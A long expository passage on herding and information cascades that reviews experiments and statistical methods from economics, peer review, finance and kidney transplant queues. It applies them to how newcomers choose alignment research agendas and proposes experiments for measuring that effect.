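People in these experiments often refuse to follow others. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of the experiments. The data contain 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. He used the pooled results to estimate how often following had paid off in each situation, so he did not have to assume that earlier players were rational. When following would have paid off, most players stuck with their own signal. The average player abandoned it only when the odds against it were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified the switch. In Weizsäcker's 2008 version of the analysis, players in these situations earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, little more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

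His estimates rely partly on estimated signal qualities instead of the true ones the experimenters set, which could make players look less rational than they were. The broad pattern still fits what happened in Chicago and Maryland.

Stubbornness of this kind hurts the person who shows it but, like Bob's overconfidence in the binary model, can help those who choose after her. Suppose each researcher's signal favours the better of two agendas 60 percent of the time, and everyone knows that people follow their own signal unless the odds against it exceed 2 to 1. When one agenda leads by two people, someone with a contrary signal faces odds of only 1.5 to 1 against it, so she follows her signal and her choice reveals it to others. A cascade starts only at a lead of three and is right 77 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if it started at a lead of two.

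The urn game results don't show that alignment researchers rarely herd. Players in the game draw a ball, know exactly how reliable it is as evidence, and have no reason to care what the other players think of them. A student choosing between interpretability and agent foundations may have only a vague impression of either, and she will have to work with the people she agrees or disagrees with.

### The same songs in separate groups

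Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people their signals, and often nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can still measure the effect of influence by starting several groups from the same conditions and letting each develop separately. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard of. Some participants saw only the songs. Others were split into separate groups and also saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started with the same songs and no downloads, so a song's quality could not explain any difference in its popularity between groups.

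Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. If research agendas behaved like songs, the popularity of a middling agenda would be weak evidence of its merits, though a very poor one would seldom become the most popular.

A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. In an experiment with 12,207 new participants, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and displayed the result. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular went on to become so, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

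A single chart could not have revealed any of this, and alignment has only one history and one set of popular agendas. Comparing several separate groups would show influence even if nobody ever learned which agenda was best. Suppose there are eight groups, and the members of each choose in sequence between two agendas, with private signals that are right 70 percent of the time. If each group falls into a cascade, all eight will settle on the same agenda only about 10 percent of the time. If each group instead has a hundred people who choose without seeing anyone else's choice, all eight will almost certainly have the same favourite.

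*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes several earlier studies of peer review that also used parallel groups, with separate panels discussing the same submissions. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels, where it often reduced agreement. If the members had been converging on the right answer, the panels should have converged too. Something in the discussions was producing agreement without accuracy, and Stelmakh and colleagues suspected that people were following whoever spoke first.

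### A trial among machine-learning reviewers

They tested this at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these experiments, it is the closest to alignment research, because the reviewers belong to the wider research community that many alignment methods and researchers come from.

Three or four reviewers assess each ICML paper. They first write separate reviews and score the paper from 1 to 6. After the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper on a private online forum. An area chair oversees the discussion, and the reviewers don't see one another's names. More senior organisers then decide whether to accept the paper.

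The researchers took 1,544 papers that had divided their reviewers and looked likely to be close calls. Each had an average score between 2.7 and 4.5, at least one score of 4 or more and at least one of 3 or less. They randomly split the papers into two groups. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they swapped the two reviewers' roles. If people follow the first speaker, papers in the first group should do better.

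The second request was meant to keep the comparison fair, because many reviewers never join the discussion. At another large conference, NeurIPS 2016, only 30 percent of reviewer-paper pairs included a message from the reviewer. Asking only the favourable reviewer to speak might therefore have helped a paper just by adding a favourable opinion. With both requests, nearly the same mix of reviewers spoke in each group, and the main difference was who went first. The organisers told no one about the experiment until reviewing was over, so reviewers had no reason to behave unusually.

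They could ask a reviewer to open the discussion but could not force anyone to do so or stop someone else from going first. The requests worked well enough to change who usually opened. The most favourable reviewer opened 53 percent of discussions in the first group and 9 percent in the second, while the least favourable opened 15 percent and 59 percent. The opening reviewer's average score for the paper was 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

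This large difference in who spoke first had no detectable effect on the outcome:

| | Favourable reviewer asked to open | Unfavourable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Opening speaker's average initial score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in opening speaker's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in all reviewers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Acceptance rate | 21% | 25% |

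Papers that a supporter introduced did slightly worse, the opposite of what herding would produce, although a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.104). The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 8 percentage points in the critics' favour to 1 point in the supporters'. The requests changed the opening speaker from a critic to a supporter in about 44 percent of papers. If the requests had no other effect, then even at the end of that range most favourable to supporters, replacing a critic with a supporter would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by only 2 or 3 points.

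Many reviewers handled several papers, so a few influential people could have distorted the results by shaping many decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues' 2020 preprint therefore includes a stricter analysis of 937 papers, in which no reviewer received more than one request. The acceptance rates were 21 and 26 percent, and the difference was again not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

The result also casts doubt on some older evidence. In several experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, the first solution anyone proposed to a group predicted the group's decision better than its members' earlier opinions did. But in most of these studies the first speaker had volunteered, and volunteers may be more assertive and so more persuasive whenever they speak. When Suzanne Weisband picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence. Her subjects knew about the random choice, however,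 which may have led them to discount what the speaker said. The ICML reviewers didn't know, so the trial is a better test of whether speaking first matters in itself.

### What the null result leaves open

The trial varied who spoke first, and everyone could already read everyone else's review. A reviewer who lowered her score because two colleagues had given the paper a 2 could have done so in either group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. The spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups, and the opening speakers also moved towards the average. Reviewers may have learned from each other's arguments, or they may have disliked standing apart. To find out which, the organisers would have had to hide the other reviews from a random half of reviewers.

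ICML also protects independent judgment in ways that a young researcher choosing an agenda can't count on. Its reviewers commit themselves in writing before they see what others think, and they don't know which of their fellow reviewers are famous. These precautions might explain the absence of herding, but the trial couldn't test this because it kept them the same throughout. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) varied whether names were hidden in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*. They randomly assigned reviewers and papers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence to anonymous or named discussions.

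The preprint discusses further limitations. The experiment compared only the two most extreme reviewers as opening speakers, so a moderate one might have a different effect. Many of the papers were probably not close calls, since area chairs later classed only 30 percent of them as borderline, compared with 18 percent of papers outside the trial. If the other 70 percent had fairly obvious outcomes, any effect on the close ones would be diluted in the overall result. Reviewers might also respond more to a change in someone's opinion than to the original opinion. A critic who opens by conceding a point could make others more generous, which would favour papers whose discussion a critic opened. Acceptance rates were slightly higher for those papers, but the difference was too small to support the idea.

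Reviewing a paper also differs from choosing what to work on. A reviewer judges finished work for someone else. A newcomer to alignment is predicting which unfinished line of work will succeed, and her choice affects her job prospects and whom she will work with. She has less evidence of her own than the reviewer and more reasons to care about popularity. So although the trial gives good grounds to doubt that the first speaker sways a panel of machine-learning reviewers, it gives very little reason to doubt that popularity sways people's choice of agenda.

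### A dossier experiment for newcomers to alignment

Suppose applicants to several fellowships and introductory courses receive the same dossier on five research agendas. For each agenda, it describes at equal length the problem, the methods, the best result, the worst failure and the argument that the work would make AI safer. A random half of applicants also see how many people work on each agenda. Before discussing the agendas with anyone, all applicants rate each one from 0 to 100 and pick the one they would most like to join. The organisers could use these picks to assign first projects, so that the choice has real consequences.

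Herding would show up as a higher share of applicants picking the most popular agenda when they see the figures than when they don't. If 30 percent pick interpretability without the figures and 40 percent with them, the figures moved a net ten people in every hundred towards it. The organisers should choose this comparison in advance, because if they test all five agendas and report whichever share changed most, they will often mistake chance variation for herding.

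The number of participants this takes follows from a standard formula. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each half needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. For a rise from 30 to 40 percent this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 354 in each half and 708 in total.

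| Share picking the popular agenda, without and with figures | People in each half | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 394 |
| 30% and 40% | 354 | 708 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,374 | 2,748 |
| 30% and 50% | 91 | 182 |

A single fellowship cohort of 50 would be far too small, because it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 67 percent. Even with 708 people, a finding of no difference would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the organisers could rule out strong herding but not a 5-point shift.

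Asking people to rate the agendas twice would make the experiment more sensitive. Everyone rates them from the dossier alone, half then see the popularity figures, and everyone rates them again. Suppose ratings typically vary between people by 25 points and the figures raise the popular agenda's rating by 5. The organisers would need about 390 people in each half if they used only the final ratings, but about 140 if they adjusted for first ratings that had a correlation of 0.8 with the second. Because the first ratings are independent impressions, comparing them with the second would also show whether some applicants moved towards the popular agenda while others moved away because they wanted to work on something neglected. Those movements could cancel out in a simple count of choices.

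The drawback is that people may cling to their first answer. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, designed a trial to test for this. They showed some reviewers a flawed version of a paper, collected a review and then corrected the flaw, while other reviewers saw only the correct version. If first scores don't influence later ones, both groups should give the same final scores. The dossier experiment could include a similar check by asking some applicants for a final rating only.

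Most applicants will already know that interpretability is popular, so an experiment that hides the figures will understate the effect. The organisers could instead show everyone a true figure but vary which one. If 12 of 20 fellows chose interpretability in one past cohort and 4 of 20 did in another, half the applicants could see the first figure and half the second. Unlike the researchers in the song experiment, the organisers wouldn't need to lie.

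A shift towards the popular agenda would show that people herd, but they might herd because they infer that earlier fellows knew something or because they like to work on what others work on. A third group could help separate these motives. Its members would see figures from a programme that they knew had assigned agendas by lottery. Those figures would contain no information about an agenda's merits, so anyone who shifted towards the popular agenda would be responding to popularity itself. Adding this group would bring the total to about 1,060 people.

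Volunteers for such a study may not be representative of the field, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. *The present and future of peer review* also raises both as weaknesses of randomised trials. Applicants who guess the study's purpose might deliberately ignore the figures. Describing it as a study of how people evaluate research agendas would be honest without revealing that purpose.

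Reading one number in a dossier is also a weaker influence than spending months among people who mostly work on the same thing. A stronger version would use separate groups, as the music experiment did. Members of each cohort would choose one after another, with a running tally visible in some cohorts but not others, and the organisers would check whether favourites varied more between the cohorts with a tally. However, people in the same cohort tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. In cohorts of 20, a correlation of just 0.05 between members' choices would nearly double the number of people needed to detect the same ten-point shift, to about 1,400, or 70 cohorts.

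## Statistical tests on records of choices and forecasts

Researchers who can't run an experiment have to work from records of what people chose or predicted. Such records are plentiful. For example, a fellowship programme can list every fellow's agenda, and a stock exchange logs every trade. But the records are hard to interpret because people in the same group tend to behave alike, and imitation is only one possible reason.

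### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the *reflection problem*. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) asked when an observer of people's behaviour can work out whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

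If most fellows at one alignment programme choose interpretability, they may have influenced one another, they may all have faced the same conditions, or people who already liked interpretability may have been more likely to apply.

A small equation shows why group averages cannot separate these explanations. Let

*y* = *βm* + *γz*

where *y* is the chance that a fellow chooses interpretability, *m* is the share of her programme that chooses it, and *z* is 1 if she trained as an engineer and 0 if she didn't. The number *β* is the strength of the group's influence, and *γ* is the effect of her own training. Now average both sides over the whole programme. The average of *y* is *m* itself, so if *e* is the share of fellows who are engineers, *m* = *βm* + *γe*, and therefore

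*m* = *γe* / (1 − *β*)

Group averages determine only the ratio *γ*/(1 − *β*). Suppose 25 percent of fellows in programme A are engineers and 20 percent choose interpretability, while in programme B the figures are 75 and 60 percent. In both programmes, the share choosing interpretability is 0.8 times the share of engineers, so the ratio is 0.8. This fits either a strong effect of training with no influence between fellows (*γ* = 0.8, *β* = 0) or half that effect with a lot of influence (*γ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5).

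Records of individuals are more useful, because the two versions predict different choices within each programme:

| Share choosing interpretability | A, non-engineers | A, engineers | B, non-engineers | B, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Influence | 10% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

If the records match the second row, non-engineers choose interpretability three times as often in B as in A, so something about the programme matters, though not necessarily imitation. Suppose nobody cares what the others choose, but engineers help their colleagues with code, which makes interpretability easier where there are many engineers. If this raises everyone's chance of choosing interpretability by 0.4 times the share of engineers, it produces exactly the second row. Manski calls this an exogenous effect because it comes from the other members' characteristics, not their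 choices. A better interpretability teacher in B could also produce the second row, as could an admissions process that favoured non-engineers who already liked the subject.

In the 1991 working-paper version, Manski shows that the method can fail even without such hidden differences. If every programme had the same share of engineers, they would all have the same average, and there would be nothing to compare. If each programme admitted only engineers or only non-engineers, the researcher could not separate the effect of training from the effect of the group. The researcher also has to know whose choices each person pays attention to. A fellow might follow her cohort, her university friends or the most popular writers on LessWrong, and the researcher cannot tell which from her behaviour alone. Manski thought this was why economists who regarded most social effects as illusory had not reached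 agreement with sociologists who considered them fundamental.

Estimating influence from such records therefore requires knowing each person's choice and background, knowing whose choices she watches, and having good reason to think that the groups do not differ in other ways that matter. Random assignment provides that reason in an experiment, but analysts working from ordinary records usually have to assume that the groups are comparable.

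### Measuring how far a group leans

Many studies of financial markets have asked a more modest question, which is whether people make the same choice more often than they would by chance. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, introduced the standard measure. For each stock in each quarter, they calculated

*H* = |*B*/(*B* + *S*) − *p*| − *AF*

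where *B* is the number of money managers who bought more of the stock, *S* is the number who sold some, and *p* is the share of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter. The adjustment factor, *AF*, is the average gap that would arise by chance if each manager independently bought with probability *p*. It is needed because separate decisions rarely divide exactly as expected, just as ten coin tosses often don't give five heads.

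The measure is easy to adapt to research agendas. Suppose 28 percent of new alignment researchers usually choose interpretability, but in one cohort of 50, 22 (44 percent) choose it. The raw gap is 0.44 − 0.28 = 0.16. If all 50 had chosen independently with a 28 percent chance each, the average gap would have been about 0.05. Subtracting this from the raw gap gives a measure of about 0.11. Independent choices at that rate would produce 22 or more about one time in a hundred.

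Something probably moved this cohort towards interpretability. Perhaps 14 of the 50 would have chosen it anyway, and 8 of the other 36 joined because their friends had. Or perhaps all 50 read the same good paper on interpretability, each judged it alone, and it persuaded 8 of the 36. The count is 22 and the measure is 0.11 in both cases, so the measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

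Lakonishok and colleagues applied their measure to trades made between 1985 and 1989 by 341 managers of 769 American pension funds. They expected to find herding, because these managers competed for the same clients and the same company evaluated them. The average value of *H* was only 0.027. If purchases made up half of all trades, this would mean that 52.7 percent of managers traded the average stock in one direction and 47.3 percent in the other. The median was 0.001. What other managers did with a stock explained less than 1 percent of the variation in what a randomly chosen manager did with it.

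Herding by this measure was higher in the stocks of the smallest fifth of companies, at 0.061, than in those of the largest fifth, at 0.016. Managers may have less public information about small companies and so watch each other more closely. They may instead react alike to the same news, or all sell small stocks that have lost value to avoid showing them to clients. Lakonishok and colleagues offer both kinds of explanation and acknowledge that their results fit either.

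The baseline can also hide herding. Because *p* is the share of purchases in the same quarter, a rush into the whole stock market would raise *p* along with the share for each stock and leave *H* unchanged. The pension data could not have shown such a rush, since the funds held almost nothing but shares. In the alignment example, the usual 28 percent may itself result from years of imitation. A cohort in which 14 of 50 people chose interpretability would then look independent, even if all 14 had copied an earlier cohort.

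The size of *H* is harder to interpret than its sign. *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (2012) concludes that the measure is a valid test of whether herding exists, in the statistical sense of correlated trading, but can give a biased estimate of its extent. In the invented cohort, members' probability of choosing interpretability rose by 16 percentage points, but *H* is only 0.11 because the formula subtracts the full gap that chance would produce without any shift. In cohorts of ten, that gap is about 0.11, so the same shift would give an average *H* of only about 0.07. Small cohorts would therefore seem to herd less than large ones even if they had shifted just as much. *The bias in a standard measure of herding* (Bellando, 2012) likewise concludes that measuring the intensity of herding this way is harder than earlier work had assumed.

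Later outcomes can provide further evidence. In *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, Wermers studied American mutual funds from 1975 to 1994 and found little herding in the average stock, but much more in small stocks and among growth-oriented funds. Over the following six months, the stocks that herds had bought did 4 percent better than those they had sold. Wermers takes this as a sign that the funds were helping prices adjust faster, which fits the idea that they were responding to good information. The result doesn't show that each fund had its own information, because funds that copied a well-informed leader would also have done well.

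The Lakonishok measure needs only a count of who chose what in each group or period, and a baseline for what people would normally have chosen. This makes it easy to use on alignment cohorts, but it would measure only clustering.

### Forecasts that lean towards the consensus

Forecasts are more informative than choices because they eventually turn out to be too high or too low. If an analyst publishes the figure she thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below, then over many forecasts the outcome should be higher than her figure about half the time, whether her figure is above or below the consensus (the average of the forecasts already published). *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) bases a test on this idea.

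Suppose the consensus expects an AI system to pass a certain exam in 24 months. Dana privately thinks the system is as likely to take more than 36 months as less, but she publishes 30 because she doesn't want to stand out. By her own estimate, there is more than a 50 percent chance that the system will take longer than 30 months. So although her forecast is later than the consensus, it will prove too late less than half the time. Similarly, if Omar privately expects 12 months and publishes 18, his forecast will prove too early less than half the time.

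The test statistic, *S*, is the average of the share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turn out too low. Honest forecasts give an *S* of one half. Herding gives less than half, because forecasters report numbers closer to the consensus than their real opinions are. More than half indicates *anti-herding*, in which forecasters exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus.

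The following invented records each contain 200 forecasts of AI milestones that were later than the consensus and 200 that were earlier.

| | Later than consensus and too late | Earlier than consensus and too early | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Herding | 76 | 84 | 0.40 |
| Anti-herding | 124 | 116 | 0.60 |
| Honest forecasts, but AI progress is unexpectedly fast | 140 | 60 | 0.50 |

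With 400 independent forecasts, *S* would differ from 0.5 by more than 0.05 by chance only about one time in twenty, so a value of 0.40 would be good evidence of herding. But forecasts of the same milestone share an outcome, so 400 forecasts of 40 milestones would give weaker evidence than 400 independent ones.

The last row shows why the test still works after a common shock. When AI progress is faster than expected, too many forecasts are too late and too few are too early, and the two errors cancel in the average. Shared information doesn't bias the test either. If every forecaster reads the same excellent report, their forecasts may fall within a month of each other, which a measure of clustering would count as herding. But the outcome is still equally likely to be earlier or later than each honest forecast, so *S* stays at one half. The test can't detect herding after an extreme shock,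 though. If every milestone arrived before anybody's forecast, all the later forecasts would be too late, none of the earlier ones would be too early, and *S* would be one half even if everyone had herded.

When Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to analysts' forecasts of company earnings, they found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information instead of herding. This bias was large, though smaller when analysts had more information. If the forecasts still looked similar, shared information explains that better than imitation does, since honest forecasts would have been closer together.

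A similar pattern appears in currency markets. Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market* analysed forecasts of nine exchange rates against the US dollar up to December 2024. About 77 percent of forecasters had an *S* above one half. One reason may be that banks and consultancies get more attention for an unusual forecast that proves right than for one close to the average.

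But random errors can produce a high *S* without any strategy. When a forecaster's random error is positive, her forecast will tend to be both above the consensus and too high, so she will look like an anti-herder even if she has never seen the consensus. Someone who trusts her own evidence too much will look like one for a similar reason. Allayioti and Garratt accept that much of the disagreement they found may reflect noise and differences of opinion. A group that herds and also makes random errors could therefore have an *S* of one half.

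They also tried a more intuitive test, checking whether forecasters who differed from the consensus later moved towards it. At first, this seemed to show herding in nearly nine cases out of ten. When they compared forecasters with an older consensus, which they were more likely to have seen, the figure fell below half. Random error can explain much of the apparent movement. If Dana always believes that a milestone is about 24 months away, but the figure she writes down varies by a few months, a forecast of 29 will usually be followed by a lower one. If the consensus is also 24, she will appear to have moved towards it. The econometrician Michael Clements called this "pseudo-herding". It is a reason for caution when AI researchers' timelines seem to converge between one survey and the next.

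Other research on analysts does find herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found in *Do Analysts Herd?* that stock prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new buy or sell recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. They infer that investors know analysts tend to herd and so take more notice when one breaks away. This inference is indirect, because investors already know the consensus and may learn less from an analyst who joins it. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* returns to earnings forecasts and tests a different prediction, that adding forecasters will make forecasts more alike if each wants to match the others and less alike if each wants to differ. Evidence from mergers of brokerage firms favoured the view that analysts want to match each other.

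These results may conflict less than they appear to. A recommendation is a choice from a short list, while an earnings forecast can be any number. Cascade theory predicts more herding when people can't adjust their actions finely, so analysts could exaggerate their differences in forecasts and still follow one another in recommendations. But this would not explain the merger result, which concerns forecasts. Even with decades of scored predictions, it is still unclear whether analysts herd.

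The overshoot test needs many dated forecasts, the consensus at the time of each, and outcomes to score them against. Forecasts of AI milestones can meet these requirements, but a researcher's choice of alignment agenda has no agreed outcome to score it against.

### Estimating what traders knew

A trader in a cascade acts regardless of his private signal, but stock exchanges record only trades. Cipriani and Guarino (2014) dealt with this in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* by writing down a model of how traders use their signals, which economists call a structural model, and finding the version that best fitted a record of real trades.

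In the model, an event may change a company's value at the start of each day. If there is an event, some traders receive private signals about whether it is good or bad for the company. The other traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. If there is no event, everyone trades for unrelated reasons.

A dealer sets a share's price and raises it when people buy. This usually discourages herding, because a trader who follows earlier buyers has to pay more. But the dealer does not know whether an event has happened, so he allows for the possibility that a run of purchases is uninformative and raises the price too slowly. An informed trader knows there has been an event, so he infers more from the same purchases. Even if his own signal is mildly bad, he may conclude that the share is worth more than its price and buy it. Cipriani and Guarino call this herd-buying, and the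 reverse herd-selling.

Fitting the model meant finding the values that made the actual sequence of trades most likely. These values include how often events happen, what share of traders are informed and how reliable the signals are. The order of trades matters. Ten purchases followed by ten sales give the same totals as twenty alternating trades, but only the run of purchases gives later traders a clear trend to follow.

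This procedure gives the range of signals that an informed trader would have overridden at each moment, and so the share of informed traders who were probably herding. It does not reveal any particular trader's signal. Signals in the model lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with bad news below 0.5. If every informed trader with a signal above 0.45 would buy after a run of purchases, those with signals between 0.45 and 0.5 would be buying against their own evidence. If signals are wrong 40 percent of the time, these traders make up about 5 percent of informed traders.

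Cipriani and Guarino fitted the model to trades in one company, Ashland Inc., during 1995, and estimated that signals were wrong about 40 percent of the time. On an average event day, 2 percent of informed traders herd-bought and 4 percent herd-sold. Herding was concentrated on certain days, with more than a tenth of informed traders herd-buying on 7 percent of event days and more than a tenth herd-selling on 11 percent. Even this small amount of herding moved the price by an average of 4 percent of the share's expected value.

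These figures depend on the model being right. An earlier model by David Easley and colleagues assumed that informed traders' signals were always correct, which ruled out herding, and it treated every sale on a good-news day as noise. Applied to the Ashland data, it would class 9 percent of trading as based on private information, compared with 19 percent in the newer model. The data rejected the assumption of perfect signals, but other assumptions could still be wrong. For example, if an uninformed investor splits a large order into many small purchases, the run might look like herding. In an online appendix, Cipriani and Guarino check their estimates by allowing uninformed traders' behaviour to be correlated over time, and they also estimate the model for several other stocks.

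A structural model of this kind needs a complete, ordered record of choices on many separate occasions and a defensible account of how people decide. A year of trading in one share provides many such occasions, since each day may have its own event, but the choice between interpretability and its rivals is more like a single very long trading day. Alignment also has no dealer who adjusts a price after each choice, so researchers would have to replace that part of the model with an account of how an agenda's appeal changes as people join it.

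### Whether scientists favour large topics

Records of scientific papers are far larger than any record of alignment researchers' choices, so they offer a better chance to see how a topic's size affects its growth. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly*, used subject codes to sort papers in four disciplines into topics. The physics data contained about 390,000 papers and the biomedical data nearly 22 million. For each new batch of papers, they counted how many earlier papers each topic already had, and found that the number of new papers a topic attracts is roughly proportional to

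*k*^*α*

where *k* is the number of earlier papers on the topic. If the exponent *α* is 0, large and small topics attract equal numbers of new papers. If it is 1, a topic with ten times as many old papers attracts ten times as many new ones. The results were:

| | *α* in top journals | *α* in other journals | New papers on a topic ten times as large (other journals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 | 8.3 times as many |
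| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 5.4 times as many |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4.4 times as many |
| Biomedical science | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.8 times as many |

Li and colleagues were surprised that mathematicians ranked highest, since mathematicians often say they choose problems independently. In every discipline, the preference for large topics was weaker in papers from top journals. It was stronger in papers with more authors, except in biomedical science.

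A positive exponent can arise without any imitation, so it is not evidence of herding. Suppose each scientist sticks to one topic for life, writes one paper a year, and never looks at others' work. A topic with ten times as many scientists will have ten times as many old papers and ten times as many new ones, so *α* will be 1. It will also be 1 if newcomers choose purely on merit and the merits of topics don't change, because the best topics will already be the largest and will keep growing fastest. In both cases, the exponent is higher than any in the table.

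Li and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the largest topics may also be the most valuable and that nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's value. The difference between journals is only suggestive, because it could mean either that scientists who follow the crowd do less original work or that editors of top journals prefer unfamiliar topics. Incentives may also draw researchers to large topics. Researchers in China favoured large topics more than those in the United States, Germany and Japan did, and Li and colleagues speculate that cash bonuses for publishing more papers were partly responsible.

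The calculation needs dated papers and a stable system for sorting them into topics. Counts of AI safety papers could supply the dates, but an exponent calculated from them would be ambiguous in the same way. To show that a topic's size itself attracts people, a researcher would have to separate newcomers from authors who stayed in the topic, and find topics of similar promise that had become larger or smaller by chance.

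## Natural experiments in markets and in science

Research topics sometimes gain or lose people for reasons unrelated to their promise. A *natural experiment* is an event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter might, though nobody arranged it for research. To study herding, economists look for an event that changed what people could see of others' choices, or who led a field, without changing the evidence on the merits. If people then choose differently, a change in the evidence can't be the reason.

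Suppose the best-known researcher in agent foundations retires because of illness. Her illness has no bearing on whether the agenda will work, so if newcomers then avoid the agenda, her presence was probably part of its appeal. If she had left because she found an error in her main theorem, newcomers might be responding to the error.

Even the illness could mislead an analyst in two ways. The researcher who fell ill may have offered jobs that disappeared when she retired, or the agenda may already have been in decline. Economists deal with the second problem by tracking a comparison group that the event did not affect. If yearly newcomers to agent foundations fall from 20 to 12 while newcomers to similar agendas fall from 20 to 16, they attribute only the extra drop of 4 to her retirement. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed alike without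 the event. Analysts can make that assumption more plausible by showing that the groups moved together beforehand.

### Kidneys that other patients refused

When an American donor dies, the transplant system offers each kidney to compatible patients one at a time, in an order that depends mainly on how long they have waited. A patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead of her refused the kidney, but not why. Their doctors may have thought the kidney was poor, or the patients may have been too ill for surgery that day.

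Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, used this queue to test whether people learn from others' choices. Patients have little time to decide, privacy rules stop them from conferring, and fashion plays no part in wanting a kidney. The data cover 9,384 decisions by 338 patients at a large organ procurement organisation in Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9 percent of offers, and accepted kidneys went, on average, to the 34th person in the queue.

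How much a patient should learn from a refusal depends on who refused. Say a kidney is equally likely to be good or bad, and the first patient's tissue matches it perfectly, so she would refuse it 20 percent of the time if it were good and 80 percent of the time if it were bad. If she refuses, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is bad. The next patient might be waiting for an ideal kidney and refuse 95 percent of good ones and 99 percent of bad ones, so his refusal hardly changes the odds. Patients further back in the queue should also take into account that some people ahead of them refused partly because others had.

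Zhang found 58 pairs in which both of a donor's kidneys were offered to the queue. The kidney accepted sooner went to the 30th patient on average, and the other went to the 45th. Zhang presents this gap as a first sign of learning, but sorting each pair by outcome guarantees a gap even without learning. If every patient had a 2.9 percent chance of accepting, regardless of others' decisions, chance alone would produce a wider gap, with averages at about the 17th and 51st patients.

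A regression gives better evidence. After adjusting for the recorded features of patients and kidneys, Zhang found that each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 percent, so thirty refusals lowered them by about a third. The adjustment matters because the raw acceptance rate does not fall along the queue. Patients in the 2nd to 13th places almost always refused, and those further back accepted somewhat more often. People near the front can be choosy because they will have priority for the next kidney too.

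The main rival explanation is that all the doctors saw a problem missing from the researcher's data, such as a damaged artery. Every patient would be inclined to refuse from the start, and refusals would accumulate without anyone learning from anyone else. This is the reflection problem again, except that the shared influence is a medical fact rather than a teacher.

To address it, Zhang fitted two versions of a statistical model. In the first, every patient knows the kidney's hidden quality, so refusals don't change how good it seems. In the second, each patient has only a separate, imperfect opinion, such as her doctor's, and infers what earlier patients thought from their refusals. Each refusal then lowers the kidney's perceived quality, by an amount that depends on how choosy the refuser was. The same patient also appears at different places in the queue for different kidneys, which helps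 separate the effect of refusals from her own tastes. The model accounts for the time a kidney has spent in cold storage and each patient's chance of a better offer later. The second version fitted the data much better than the first, by a margin that chance would almost never produce.

Zhang notes that this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that hidden quality and errors of opinion both follow bell curves. If a few kidneys had severe defects that every doctor noticed, a bell curve would describe hidden quality badly, and the learning version might fit better for that reason alone. Zhang also found that a version in which patients told one another their doctors' opinions fitted better than one in which they learned nothing from others, even though no such sharing took place. Zhang attributes the better fit to a term for patients' attitudes to risk, which happened to reproduce part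 of the pattern along the queue.

If the learning model is right, the patients herded, because earlier refusals led some to turn down kidneys they would otherwise have accepted. But they were not in a cascade as Bikhchandani and colleagues define it, because their own doctors' opinions still affected their choices. Zhang leaves open whether the patients inferred anything from the refusals or simply copied them.

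Zhang then used the fitted model to simulate patients' decisions under different conditions, and compared them with the decisions they would make if they knew each kidney's true quality:

| | Patients use only their own doctor's opinion | They also see earlier refusals | They also know earlier patients' doctors' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.2% | 89.1% | 97.3% |
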